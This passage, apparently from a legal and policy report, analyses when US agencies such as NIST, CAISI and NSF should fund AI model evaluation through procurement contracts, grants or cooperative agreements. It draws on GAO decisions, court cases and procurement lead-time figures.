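The majority in *Hymas* relied heavily on the Service's legal authority to assist farmers. But HUD lost its case even though the Housing Act declares a policy of assisting states and their political subdivisions with affordable housing. The court has not explained how specific an agency's authority must be before an intermediary counts as a recipient of assistance.

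A difference in the federal agencies' obligations might reconcile the cases. HUD had binding obligations to pay particular owners and used the housing agencies to carry them out, while the Service had a general duty to conserve wildlife but no obligation to provide crops to anyone. If this is the real distinction, an agency has more freedom to support outside work that advances its general mission than to hand over a task it has already promised to perform. But the majority did not explain its decision this way, so an agency would be taking a risk by relying on the distinction.

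It is also unclear how much staffing matters. Both GAO and Judge Stoll treated the likelihood that agency staff would otherwise do the work as strong evidence of a purchase. The *Hymas* majority barely addressed the point, although growing the crops with refuge staff had been one of the Service's options. In the HUD case, the government had argued that the test is too broad, since federal employees could perform almost any task that a state takes on under a federal program. The test works better if it is based on what the agency would actually have done, which the evidence in both cases made it possible to assess.

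Judges may also disagree about how far to defer to the agency. Both decisions treated the classification as a question of law for the court, but the *Hymas* majority emphasized agencies' "flexibility" and wrote that Congress had not required particular instruments in particular situations. Stoll answered that an agency "shall" use a procurement contract when section 6303 applies. In *Important Decision Issued On Challenges to Financial Assistance Awards*, the law firm Feldesman expected the ruling to make such awards harder to challenge.

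That expectation is less secure now. The majority drew on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, though it did not reopen earlier cases decided under it. *Hymas* remains a precedent, but agencies can no longer count on courts to accept their reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

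### A nonprofit that tests models for a short-staffed agency

Suppose Congress has told an agency to evaluate whether new AI models can help people carry out cyberattacks. The agency has only two employees who can do this, so it pays a nonprofit $3 million to test ten models over a year. The nonprofit gives detailed results to the agency and the developers, then publishes a summary.

The HUD decision supports classifying the award as a contract, because the agency has a task, lacks the staff for it and is paying the nonprofit to do it. The developers and the public also benefit, but under the Senate committee's rule their benefit does not change the agency's purpose toward the nonprofit. GAO would probably ask who would test the models if the nonprofit withdrew. If the agency's two employees would then test as many of the ten as they could, the payment looks like compensation for services.

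A lawyer defending a cooperative agreement would start with *Hymas*. Suppose another law lets the agency support independent organizations that test AI models, and this nonprofit already has its own testing program. The money lets it expand the program, buy computing time and train more testers. The nonprofit chooses the models and methods, and the agency's two specialists advise. The agency learns something useful from the results, but the lawyer could call this an indirect benefit to the agency's mission, like the Service's benefit from having the birds fed.

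On the original facts, the argument for a contract is considerably stronger. The agency is paying for ten tests because it has to evaluate models and cannot do enough of the work itself. Neither the published summary nor the nonprofit's charitable status changes that. The argument for assistance becomes credible only with the added facts, above all the law that allows support for independent testers and the nonprofit's freedom to choose its own models. Even then, the agency would have trouble justifying assistance if its budget request had described the $3 million as a substitute for staff it could not hire.

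## Confirming the power to give support and choosing between a grant and a cooperative agreement

In the example of the short-staffed agency, the argument for a cooperative agreement depended on a law that lets the agency support independent testers. An official has to find such a law before making any grant or cooperative agreement, because a federal agency has no built-in power to give away the government's money or property. It can, however, buy what it needs for its own work without special permission.

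GAO usually cites B-210655 for this rule. In that 1983 decision, it ruled against the Energy Department over the campus forums on nuclear energy. GAO relied on the decision three years later in the pesticide case, when it refused to assume, without clear evidence that Congress had intended to allow such support, that agencies could donate money to outside bodies for their own purposes, "however meritorious". A university's plan to improve AI testing might deserve federal money, but its merit doesn't give any agency the power to fund it.

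An agency also can't gain this power by taking money from an agency that has it. The Council on Environmental Quality asked GAO whether it could accept grant money from other agencies and pass it on under a cooperative agreement. By law, the Council's fund could pay only for study contracts sponsored jointly with other agencies and for projects among federal agencies. GAO said these limits applied even when the other agency could make grants itself. The same would apply to an AI testing office that received money from a research funder.

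### Why the 1977 Act does not supply the power

Section 7(a) of the original Act "authorized and directed" agencies to use the instruments that the Act required, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". According to the Senate report, an agency authorized to use only one of the three instruments could now use the others as well, unless another law specifically prohibited it. Read broadly, the clause gave agencies that could previously only sign contracts the power to make grants.

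GAO's general counsel, Socolar, rejected that reading in a 1980 memorandum, *Interpretation of Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977*. He conceded that the Act's language could support it but thought Congress was only trying to fix a problem of wording. Older statutes used words like "grant" and "contract" loosely, and Congress did not want to amend them one by one. In his view, the Act therefore let an agency ignore the label in its statute and use the instrument that matched the relationship the statute allowed. He quoted an Energy Department lawyer who had denied that the Act was a "bootstrap" for agencies to enlarge their powers.

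Little now supports the broad reading. The memorandum was an internal opinion, and Socolar warned that its examples were not final decisions. But the Senate committee took the same view in 1981, writing that the Act "was never intended to be an independent grant of authority". Congress then left out section 7(a) when it reorganized this part of federal law in 1982. According to the editors' notes in U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts*, the clause duplicated sections 6303 to 6305.

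### Looking for the power in an agency's own statute

The statute need not contain the word "grant". Socolar's example was Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Its statute did not mention grants or cooperative agreements, but it authorized payments to help states provide medical care, which is assistance. Because the statute directed this money to states, the federal health department could not make Medicaid grants directly to doctors or patients. It could still hire a firm to check whether states were following the rules, because checking was part of the department's own job.

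At the other extreme, the General Services Administration, which finds office space for federal agencies, could not give landlords a grant to provide that space. It had no authority to assist landlords and was only renting offices.

Some statutes authorize both grants and contracts. A 1978 job training law let the Secretary of Labor run experimental projects through "grants to or contracts with" public agencies and private organizations. Socolar imagined a project to test a way for cities to train young people, which the Labor Department could later offer to other cities as a model. He found it hard to say whether the government would be buying the results or supporting the innovation, and he thought agencies had discretion in such cases. A benchmark that an agency funds partly so that other laboratories can copy it would be hard to classify for the same reason. Even when a statute allows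 either instrument, the agency must still apply the principal-purpose test.

### What NIST's statutes allow

NIST has the power to give assistance because its general statute in the U.S. Code lets it enter into contracts, including "grants and cooperative agreements or other transactions, as may be necessary" for its work. Congress added grants and cooperative agreements to this provision in 2007 and, according to the Code's amendment history, rewrote it in 2022, adding the reference to other transactions.

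The U.S. Code section on NIST's AI work repeats almost the same list. It also lets NIST support institutes that advance "measurement science", standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI. This power is probably more useful than the list of instruments to an official planning a university grant on AI testing, because it identifies something Congress wanted NIST to support.

The list probably covers more than NIST's own needs, even though it refers to what is necessary in the conduct of NIST's work. It includes grants and cooperative agreements, which are not for meeting an agency's own needs, so Congress would have had little reason to include them if the list were limited to those needs. Still, an official can better justify an award by also citing a specific purpose of support.

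Other laws give some indication of which testing work Congress considers suitable for assistance. A U.S. Code provision lets AI research institutes spend federal assistance on testbeds, which are facilities where users can evaluate AI systems. Congress has therefore accepted that assistance can pay for evaluation infrastructure, at least at those institutes. The National AI Initiative, in the U.S. Code (2020), directs the President, acting through agency heads, to provide steady support for AI research through grants, cooperative agreements and testbeds, but this broad instruction would be weak authority for a particular award.

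Congress sometimes limits who can receive support. Under a computer security program in the U.S. Code, NIST's director may award grants or cooperative agreements to institutions of higher education. A nonprofit evaluator that is not a university could not get one of those awards, though NIST might be able to support it under the general provision.

NIST must still follow the 1977 Act when choosing an instrument, even though its general provision lets it set whatever terms it considers appropriate. Congress can override the Act explicitly, as it did in a 1991 law that let the Fish and Wildlife Service make grants and cooperative arrangements for wetlands conservation "notwithstanding" the Act. NIST's provision has no such wording, so NIST needs a contract when it is mainly buying something.

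### Whether CAISSI has a power of its own

CAISI is part of NIST, so it can use NIST's powers and does not need its own. A bill published by the Senate Commerce Committee would add the center to NIST's statute as a new section 22B, under the center's earlier name. A bill confers no authority, so an official would have to cite a provision that is already law.

An appropriation for the center does not automatically authorize it to give the money to others, but Congress can word an appropriation to remove doubt. The Interior Department had long paid the expenses of American Samoa's courts when GAO had to decide whether the relationship was a grant. According to *Federal Assistance*, Congress resolved any doubt by providing the next year's money expressly "for grants to the judiciary in American Samoa". Similar wording in CAISI's appropriation would help an official defend a grant to an evaluator.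 If the appropriation were for the center's general operations, the official would have to rely on NIST's statutes.

### How the National Science Foundation differs

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is in an easier position because it advances science mainly by funding proposals from researchers around the country. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's AI investment at more than $700 million a year. If a professor proposes to study whether benchmark scores predict performance at real work, NSF can fund the project even if it doesn't need the answer for its own tests.

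NIST could make a grant for the same study, but it has a testing center that might use the findings immediately. This makes it less clear that NIST would really be giving support, even though it has the legal power to do so. NSF would face the same doubt if it needed a result itself. For example, NSF should use a contract to have a company check the security of an AI system that NSF staff will use.

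### What counts as substantial involvement

Once an agency has the power to give assistance and has decided that support is its main purpose, it must choose between a grant and a cooperative agreement. The choice depends on whether "substantial involvement" between the agency and the recipient is "expected" in carrying out the funded activity.

The word "expected" means that the choice depends on the agency's plans when it makes the award. A grant was not necessarily a mistake if agency staff later step in to deal with unforeseen trouble. But an agency that already plans to have its scientists write half the test questions should use a cooperative agreement.

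The Act does not define "substantial", but the Senate report gave examples. One was a new or complex project that would benefit from federal management or technical help, such as developing an information system. Another was collaboration on research, planning or problem-solving. A third was monitoring that would let an agency redirect one project because of its links to other projects. The last was federal help in the early stages of programs such as welfare.

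All four could occur in AI testing. An agency's engineers might help a university build a secure computer network for hacking tests, or its chemists might write questions with the university's chemists. If the agency funded several related studies, it might ask one team to change its scoring to make the results comparable. It might also train a new group of evaluators for a year and then leave them to work on their own.

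In August 1978, the White House budget office told agencies to limit their involvement in assisted work to "the minimum consistent with program requirements". This guidance on the Act was still in effect when GAO published *Federal Assistance* in 2006. The Act also gave agencies no authority to become more involved than other statutes allowed. An agency therefore needs a reason for each part it plans to take in the work, and if it has no such reason, it should make a grant.

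Under the guidance, senior officials decided as a matter of policy how involved the agency would usually be in a program. They could still choose a different instrument for an individual award, so a testing program that normally used cooperative agreements could make a grant to a university that needed no help. Socolar thought the guidance explained an agency's authority to choose between grants and cooperative agreements better than it explained the boundary with procurement. In 1981 GAO asked the budget office to distinguish all three instruments more clearly.

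### Separating joint work from oversight

In a 2005 decision, GAO held that an agency "may not disassociate itself from the performance of its grant". The Single Audit Act also requires agencies to monitor how recipients use federal awards. The budget office's guidance accordingly counted only participation in the funded activity, not oversight, as substantial involvement.

For a university building a cyberattack benchmark, oversight would include asking why computing costs had doubled or whether the team had finished the tasks it promised. An agency specialist who rewrote the tasks, ran them on several models and helped interpret the results would be doing part of the research. If the agency had planned this involvement from the start, it should have used a cooperative agreement.

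Reviews during a project are harder to classify. Suppose the university must show the agency its draft benchmark before testing begins. The review is fairly ordinary oversight if the agency only checks that the draft matches the approved plan, but it becomes joint work if agency scientists decide which questions to keep. Both might appear in the agreement as "agency review", so the official should describe what the staff will do.

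### When involvement starts to look like a purchase

Cooperative agreements are riskier for AI testing than for many other kinds of research, because an agency that tests models has strong reasons to direct the work. It may know that a worrying model is about to be released or have to brief other officials by a deadline, and an outside team it already funds would be a convenient source of answers.

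Suppose an agency supports a university study of how well AI models find flaws in software. The agency's specialists help design the tasks, then ask the team to add a model released that week, replace two tasks with two that address another department's concerns, and report by Friday. Each request might pass as normal participation in a cooperative agreement, but together they turn the study into a test the agency has ordered for its own use.

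An agency that is mainly ordering tests cannot avoid a contract by working more closely with the tester, because support must be the main purpose of a grant or cooperative agreement. The agency could argue that Congress expected this kind of direction, since the Senate report mentioned federal project management and redirection of the work, but those examples only help an agency choose between a grant and a cooperative agreement.

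However, choosing the models does not by itself turn an award into a purchase, just as detailed specifications did not in the solar case. The agency's reason for choosing them is better evidence of whether it is making a purchase. For example, an agency might ask three universities studying the reliability of benchmarks to use the same five models so that it can compare their findings, which fits the Senate report's example of related projects. If the agency instead chooses a model because it must decide next month whether to warn the public about that model, this suggests that it needs a service.

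Deadlines also need a reason. A yearly report helps the agency supervise the award, and several teams exchanging data may need a shared date. A deadline chosen to suit the agency's next briefing is much more like a delivery date in a procurement contract.

An agency can reduce the risk by recording what its staff will contribute and why the research needs it. The recipient should normally have the final say on models, methods and publication, and any limits should relate to the shared research or to security. If the agency urgently needs a particular model tested, it should buy that test under a separate contract. This would be inconvenient if the university team were the only one ready to do the work, but requesting the test under the cooperative agreement would make that agreement harder to defend.

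### NIST's awards for AI centers

In September 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, NIST announced $6 million for Carnegie Mellon University to establish a joint center for research on testing and evaluating AI. A center in which university and government scientists share the research fits the Senate report's example of collaboration, so its funding is easier to justify as a cooperative agreement than as a grant. The funding would be harder to justify as assistance of any kind if NIST mainly used the center to test models it had chosen for its own purposes.

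NIST's centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure are harder to classify. NIST announced them in December 2025, with $20 million and the nonprofit MITRE as its partner. One was meant to make American manufacturers more productive, and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE already ran a cybersecurity research center for NIST under a contract, so neither the word "center" nor a nonprofit partner shows that an award is assistance.

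In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would carry out two of its efforts for the Genesis Mission, a national AI program, through these centers. Supporting manufacturers and infrastructure operators could well be a public purpose. But if NIST has promised to do the work itself and is paying a partner to do it, the arrangement begins to resemble HUD's use of housing agencies, and the official should consider a procurement contract for that part.

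## Sorting common evaluation arrangements into the right instrument

NIST has bought cybersecurity tests under a procurement contract, signed a CRADA with a nonprofit that makes privacy software, and tested developers' models under voluntary agreements. The table shows which instrument US rules favor for each of seven common arrangements if the agency is paying and has the legal power to give support.

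| Arrangement | Usual instrument | Deciding fact | Change that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private benchmark built to the agency's order | Procurement contract | The agency needs the test for its own evaluations | The evaluator designs the test for other laboratories and controls its content |
| A report on a named, unreleased model | Procurement contract | The agency wants an answer about that model | The evaluator picks the model for its own study and decides what to publish |
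| Open research on evaluation methods | Grant, or cooperative agreement if agency scientists share the work | The researchers are pursuing their own question for a wide audience | The agency needs the method for a test it has to run |
| A public benchmark whose tasks the agency picks | Procurement contract | The agency picks tasks to fill gaps in its own testing | The agency sets a broad topic and the evaluator picks the tasks |
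| General support for a nonprofit that also tests on call | Grant for the support, contract for the tests | The agency can order tests for its own use | The agency gives up the right to order tests, which leaves only the grant |
| Model hosting | Procurement contract | The agency runs its own tests on the service | The agency gives outside researchers the use of the service for their own work |
| Training new evaluators | Grant or cooperative agreement | The trainees work outside the federal government | The agency fills the places with federal staff |

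### Benchmarks built to order

In September 2025, NIST placed an order with Analygence for tasks that measure the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models. HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025), a copy of the federal contract record, lists the one-year order at up to $2,095,338, of which NIST initially committed about $814,000. NIST received two bids, having limited the competition to small businesses under a standing NIST contract for cybersecurity and privacy support.

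A procurement contract was the right choice because NIST's testing center has a cyber team that runs evaluations of this kind and needs tasks for them. The order also pays for labor hours, so NIST was buying people's time to write tasks for it.

NIST had described a similar need in March 2025, when it looked for contractors to help test whether models can do software engineering and AI research, or sabotage that work. NIST (2025) listed "the Government's minimum needs" as benchmarks, scoring systems and tasks with data on how long human experts take to finish them. An official who uses that phrase will have trouble arguing later that the project belonged to the evaluator. NIST also bought its chemical and biological evaluations by contract.

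A grant could fit if a university were already building a hacking benchmark for other laboratories and wanted money to finish it. The university would choose the tasks and decide who could use them. It could still keep the answers secret, as long as other laboratories, and not only the agency, could use the benchmark.

### Public benchmarks whose tasks the agency picks

In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale built it with CAISSI, tested about 30 frontier models on it, and kept the questions private. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

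NIST and Scale worked under a CRADA, so NIST could not pay Scale. If NIST had wanted to pay, its choice of chemistry would have been weak evidence of a purchase, because every research program has to choose a field. In the solar case, the Energy Department chose the type of generator, and GAO still approved a cooperative agreement.

If NIST chose the individual questions, that would be much stronger evidence, especially if it chose them to cover something its existing tests missed. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the benchmark was "giving the government another tool" for assessing AI risk. If that were the main purpose of a paid agreement, the government would need to use a contract, even if the evaluator published the scores. But this is Scale's description of its product, and NIST might describe its purpose differently.

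### Reports on unreleased models

An agency that pays an outside evaluator to report on one unreleased model is almost certainly buying a service. CAISSI's staff already write reports, briefings and memos for government readers. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. If the center paid for a report that only officials would read, it could hardly claim that the payment's main purpose was to support the evaluator's work for the public.

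An evaluator that publishes its own series of model reports might qualify for a grant. A grant is harder to arrange for work on an unreleased model, because the developer controls access and may trust only the government with the model. An evaluator that gets access only by helping the agency is working on the agency's project.

The government gets access to models through agreements with their developers. MeriTalk described the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, as memoranda of understanding (MOUs) that let the center test major models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. A Commerce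 Department spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

NIST's announcement mentions no payment in either direction. EPA's *Planning Considerations*, an archived training manual for staff who manage grants, says that an agreement that transfers nothing of value is probably a memorandum of understanding, not assistance.

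An unpaid arrangement can still be procurement, though. OPM paid nothing for the health plan survey, and GAO still found that it should have used a contract. Section 6303 also covers barter, so a critic could argue that developers trade access to their models for the government's findings. That argument looks fairly weak, because OPM had another organization carry out a survey that was OPM's job, whereas NIST does the testing itself. Competition would also achieve little, since only Google can offer access to an unreleased Google model. If NIST started paying a developer for access, it would be buying something and would need a contract.

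### Open research on evaluation methods

In the EPA manual's model justification for a research grant, the project would improve general understanding of when economic incentives help protect the environment, and its main audience would be industry, state, tribal and local governments, nonprofits, community groups and academics. An official could write much the same justification for a university study of whether benchmark scores predict performance at real work. If agency scientists planned to take part in the research, a cooperative agreement would be the right form of assistance, as with NIST's university center for AI testing.

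The manual also includes a harder training example. EPA had a new computer model for predicting vehicle emissions, and the nonprofit Coordinating Research Council would check it against published measurements for $50,000. The argument for a grant was that the Council's members had done extensive planning before EPA became involved, and that state and local air quality planners would get outside confirmation that the model worked. But the Council would be checking EPA's own software, which EPA had not yet formally approved.

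The right instrument depends on whether EPA needed the check before it could approve the model. If it did, EPA was buying quality control, which points to a procurement contract. If EPA was going to approve the model anyway and the Council wanted to know how good the model was, a grant is easier to defend. The same question would arise if a university offered to check whether one of NIST's benchmarks measures what NIST thinks it measures.

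NIST has also done research on evaluation methods without paying its partner. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint work with a nonprofit whose open-source software lets organizations compute on data held by others. The partners are studying how to test an AI system when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the findings to help its own evaluations and to inform voluntary standards for others, so the project has both a government and a public purpose.

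Under the CRADA statute, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner can contribute money. The statute also excludes procurement contracts and cooperative agreements from the definition of a CRADA, so an agency cannot make a purchase lawful by calling it a CRADA. If NIST wanted to pay OpenMined's engineers, it would need a separate award and would have to identify that award's main purpose in the usual way. CRADAs are therefore most useful with partners that can cover their own costs, which many small evaluators cannot.

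### Model hosting

In early 2026 NIST looked for companies that could host open-weight models for its testing center. NIST wrote in the notice, reproduced in SamSearch's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), that President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to evaluate such models for national security risks, and that the center "requires access" to hosting to do so.

The host would have to offer new models within a few business days of their release and handle surges in use without making the center reserve capacity in advance. It could not keep data from the tests, and all its equipment had to be in the United States. NIST wanted a price in line with the industry and expected to award a contract by June 2026. Nothing here suggests assistance, because the center would be using an ordinary commercial service for a task the administration had given it.

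If the agency wants to give university researchers free computing for their own studies, it would still buy the computing from the host under a contract, but it could give the researchers the use of it under a grant. This is possible because the "thing of value" a grant transfers can be a service. EPA did this when it could buy equipment or services more efficiently than the recipient could, and called it an "in-kind contribution".

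### Training new evaluators

The right instrument for a training award depends largely on who attends. In another of its model justifications, EPA approves a cooperative agreement for a university to teach state and local officials and nonprofit members about the health effects of air pollution. EPA staff could help develop the curriculum and teach if the university invited them. But the university would select the trainees and have the final say on content and instructors, and none of the money would pay to train federal employees.

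An agency could use the same terms to support a university course that teaches students and staff from outside laboratories how to test AI models. If it reserved half the places for federal testers, it should buy those places under a contract. The University of Kansas conference went wrong partly because so many EPA employees attended.

A course with only outside trainees can also be a purchase if the practical work consists of the agency's own tests. Two weeks of learning to attack a practice network is education for the trainees, but if they then spend ten months testing models for the agency, the agency is mainly getting their labor.

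### A nonprofit that also tests on call

Some nonprofits do their own research but can also test a model at short notice. An agency that wants to keep such a group in business for emergencies can buy its availability, although this can look like general support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, to assess the government's standards for frontier models. The centers it names keep secure facilities and technical staff ready under contracts with the Defense Department.

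In a hypothetical case, an agency wants to pay a nonprofit $2 million, a fifth of CAISSI's annual funding, for a year's work. The nonprofit would use $1.4 million to test models whenever the agency asked. It would spend the other $600,000 on its own research into why an AI model's scores vary when a test is repeated, and would publish the results.

A single cooperative agreement for the whole $2 million would be improper. Tests for the agency take up 70 percent of the money, which is strong evidence that the main purpose is to buy them, though the Act sets no percentage. The official could check by asking whether the agency would pay for each part alone. If it would pay for the tests without the research, but not for the research without the tests, it is mainly making a purchase.

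A single $2 million contract would satisfy the Act, but the agency would be buying a study it does not need for itself, which conflicts with the purchasing regulation's policy on research. Competing bids would also be awkward to compare. Another evaluator might offer the same tests for less money but have no comparable research planned, and the agency would have to decide how much to count the missing research against that bid.

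Two awards would avoid these problems. The agency would sign a $1.4 million contract that set out the kinds of tests, the prices and the delivery times. It would also make a $600,000 grant for the nonprofit's research plan, if a law authorized it to support such research. An engineer who worked on both would have to charge each hour to the right award.

The agency would have to keep the grant and the contract separate during the year as well. If it needed only $900,000 worth of tests, it could not tell the nonprofit to spend the other $500,000 on research, because it had set that money aside for a purchase. The nonprofit also could not use the grant to write a benchmark that it would then run for the agency under the contract, because the agency would be getting part of its test through the grant.

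If the amounts were reversed, with $1.4 million for research and $600,000 for tests, the agency could argue for a single cooperative agreement. Research would probably be the main purpose, and EPA's manual allows an agency to get "incidental benefits" from assistance. But $600,000 worth of tests done to order is a lot to call incidental, so a separate contract for the tests would still be safer.

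### What section 6308 allows

Section 6308 of the 1977 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, makes it easier for an agency to defend using two instruments when a jointly financed project draws on "more than one program or appropriation". If the $1.4 million came from the agency's testing budget and the $600,000 from a separate research program, the agency could treat the work as one project and still use both a contract and a grant.

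The section does not mention a project with a single source of money. If the whole $2 million came from one program and one appropriation, the official would need another argument for using two instruments. The best argument is that the tests and the research are separate projects, though they involve the same nonprofit, and sections 6303 to 6305 do not require an agency to combine them.

The wording of those sections leaves some room for dispute. Section 6303 refers to the principal purpose of "the instrument", which suggests judging each agreement alone. Sections 6304 and 6305 refer to the principal purpose of "the relationship", which a critic could read as covering all the agency's dealings with the nonprofit. The critic could also argue that Congress would not have needed section 6308 if agencies could always divide a project. The official's position is much stronger if each part has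 its own plan and budget and the agency would fund either part without the other.

Section 6308 does not let an agency relabel part of a purchase as a grant. Splitting the $1.4 million into a contract for running the tests and a grant for "developing testing capacity" would not justify the grant if the agency ordered both, because the money would still pay for tests the agency wants. The section also gives agencies no power to make grants.

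### Signs that a grant is really a purchase

The EPA manual lists four signs that an agency wants work for its own direct use. The agency writes the specifications, needs the results by a certain date, needs them for a particular purpose, or will soon turn them into a regulation or other product of its own with little further work. In an award for AI testing, an official should also look for these:

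- The agency can name models for testing after it has made the award.
- Reports are due just before model releases or government meetings.
- The agency sees the results first and can stop the evaluator from publishing them.
- The budget sets a price for each test.
- The agency counts the evaluator's tests as its own output when it asks Congress for money.
- Staff emails show that the agency chose a grant because a contract would take too long.

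Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A university might price each test because computing is its largest research cost, and an agency might need to see results early in case they would help an attacker. Several signs together are harder to explain, and the last two are especially damaging because they are the agency's own account of why it wanted the work.

### The note for the file

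EPA and the Department of the Interior both had policies that called for a written justification in the file. EPA staff could not simply state that the agency would get no direct benefit, or that the public would benefit. They had to explain how the work would advance the recipient's own efforts, and they could not justify a cooperative agreement by its "mutual benefit" to the agency and the recipient. These rules on what counted as a justification applied only to EPA, but they follow the 1977 Act closely, and a testing agency could adopt them.

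The note for the $1.4 million contract can be very short, because the agency only has to record that it needs the tests for its own evaluations. The note for the $600,000 grant needs more detail. If the facts supported it, the official might write:

> The nonprofit proposed this research to advance its own work on the reliability of AI tests. It will study why scores change when a test is repeated and publish its methods and results for universities, companies and other laboratories. It chooses the models and decides what to publish. The agency has not ordered any test or report under this award and does not need the findings for a planned decision. The statute cited above authorizes the agency to support this research. Agency staff will monitor progress and spending but do not expect to take part in the work, so the agency is using a grant. The agency is also buying tests from the same nonprofit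 under a separate contract funded by a different program, and would make this grant even without that contract.

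## Estimating how long each US instrument takes

An official who picks a grant because a contract would take too long is ignoring the principal-purpose test and may not save time. Commerce Department figures suggest that a large negotiated contract takes longer than a grant. But a simplified purchase, or an order under an existing contract, is often quicker than either.

The estimate also depends on what the agency is waiting for, because signing an award, getting a first result and switching the work to a newly released model can take very different amounts of time.

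### Which days the official figures count

Agencies call the time it takes to award a contract "procurement administrative lead time". Under the definition used by the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2021), it runs from the date of the first solicitation to the date of the award. It excludes the weeks staff spend deciding what to test, writing the statement of work and finding the money. For some orders, the official start date is the award date, so the recorded time is zero.

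Agencies' own planning tables usually count from when the contracting office has a complete request. GAO's figures on research awards to small businesses, the best available for comparing instruments near NIST, count from a later point, when the agency stops accepting applications. Comparing these numbers without adjusting them would make research awards look faster than they are. None of the figures includes the time needed to build and run a test.

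### Competed contracts and simplified purchases

For a competed contract, program staff first describe what they need and get the spending approved. The contracting office then publishes a solicitation, answers bidders' questions and collects the offers, and technical staff score them. The contracting officer may negotiate with the strongest bidders before choosing one, and a bid protest can then delay the process. The evaluator starts writing tasks only after these steps, so the first usable result may still be months away.

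A simplified purchase has the same basic steps but shorter procedures, and the agency can ask for quotations instead of full proposals. Agencies can use this route for certain commercial services up to a price ceiling, which was $7.5 million until the government raised it in 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). NIST treated the development of chemical and biological tests as a commercial service, so fairly large purchases of AI testing can qualify.

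The legal minimum periods are short. Under *FAR Overhaul*, an agency making a larger purchase of commercial services can publish its notice and solicitation together, and only has to give bidders a "reasonable opportunity to respond". If a trade agreement covers the purchase, bidders get 10 days if the agency listed the purchase in its annual forecast and 40 days if it did not. For larger noncommercial purchases, the agency generally publishes a notice 15 days before the solicitation and then allows 30 days for offers. For research and development contracts, it must allow 45 days from the first notice.

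These minimums come from an unfinished rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Nearly all agencies already follow the new text through "deviations", which are authorized departures from the codified rules. By late September 2026, the government had formally proposed eight of the 12 rules needed to make the rewrite permanent, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). It had given no date for the final versions.

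The minimums for commercial services may soon move to another part of the regulation (National Law Review, *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, 2026). The rules will keep changing after that, because the proposals include a review at least every four years (White House, *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes*, 2026).

The rewrite probably won't much change how long bidders have to respond when the government buys commercial testing. The older text, in *Subpart 5.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, already exempted commercial services from the 30-day minimum response time and let the contracting officer set a time that suited the purchase.

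Agencies normally take much longer than the minimum. NOAA (2016), the Commerce Department's weather and oceans agency, attached the department's standard lead times from December 2015 to a memo on year-end deadlines. These assume the contracting office starts with a complete request and all necessary approvals.

| Type of purchase | Value | Calendar days to award |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified purchase, commercial | $25,001 to $700,000 | 30 to 60 |
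| Simplified purchase, commercial | Above $700,000 | 60 to 120 |
| Order under a standing task-order contract | Any amount | 30 to 60 |
| Competitive proposals | $150,000 to $700,000 | 90 to 120 |
| Competitive proposals | $700,001 to $1.5 million | 120 to 180 |
| Competitive proposals | Above $1.5 million | 240 to 360 |

A $2 million set of tests could therefore take two to four months as a simplified purchase, or eight months to a year through competitive proposals. The department allowed just as long for a contract without open competition, even an urgent one, so going straight to one evaluator may not be quick.

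The table is old, and its figures are planning allowances, not measurements. Marine Corps Installations East's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time* allows longer, at 150 days for commercial services worth between $250,000 and $7 million. GAO found that median times for Defense Department contracts and orders above $250,000 generally decreased from fiscal year 2019 to 2022, but varied with value, contract type and amount of competition.

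### How NIST bought chemical and biological evaluations

NIST began this purchase on April 22, 2025, a week after President Trump ordered the rewrite of the FAR. It wanted evaluators to help it, "on an as needed basis", assess the chemical and biological capabilities and risks of frontier models. It used simplified procedures and opened the competition to all bidders. The dates come from copies of NIST's notices on SamSearch, in Loren Data's *SAM Daily* (2025) and on GovernmentContracts, and from a contract record discussed below.

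| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | NIST publishes its first notice, with responses due May 9 | 0 |
| May 29 | NIST issues its fourth amendment and moves the deadline to June 17 | 37 |
| June 17 | Bidding closes | 56 |
| August 14 | NIST signs basic ordering agreements with five evaluators | 114 |
| October 17 | NIST places an order with SecureBio | 178 |

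The winners were Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST could place orders with them for a year, with four optional one-year extensions, under a total ceiling of $3 million. Signature Science (2025) offered laboratory studies of whether a novice using an AI model can do expert-level scientific work. It also offered red-teaming by specialists in chemical and biological threats.

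NIST spent 56 days getting bids and 58 more choosing the winners. The legal minimums account for little of this time. The May notice in *SAM Daily* shows that bidding closed 39 days later than NIST first planned, after three amendments that answered bidders' questions and a fourth that changed the statement of work. A more settled statement of work would probably have saved more time than any change to the regulation.

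NIST also needed approvals under one of Trump's cost-cutting orders before it could award anything. It warned bidders that without them it might cancel the purchase and would not pay for the work they had done. It is unclear from the notices whether the approvals delayed the award.

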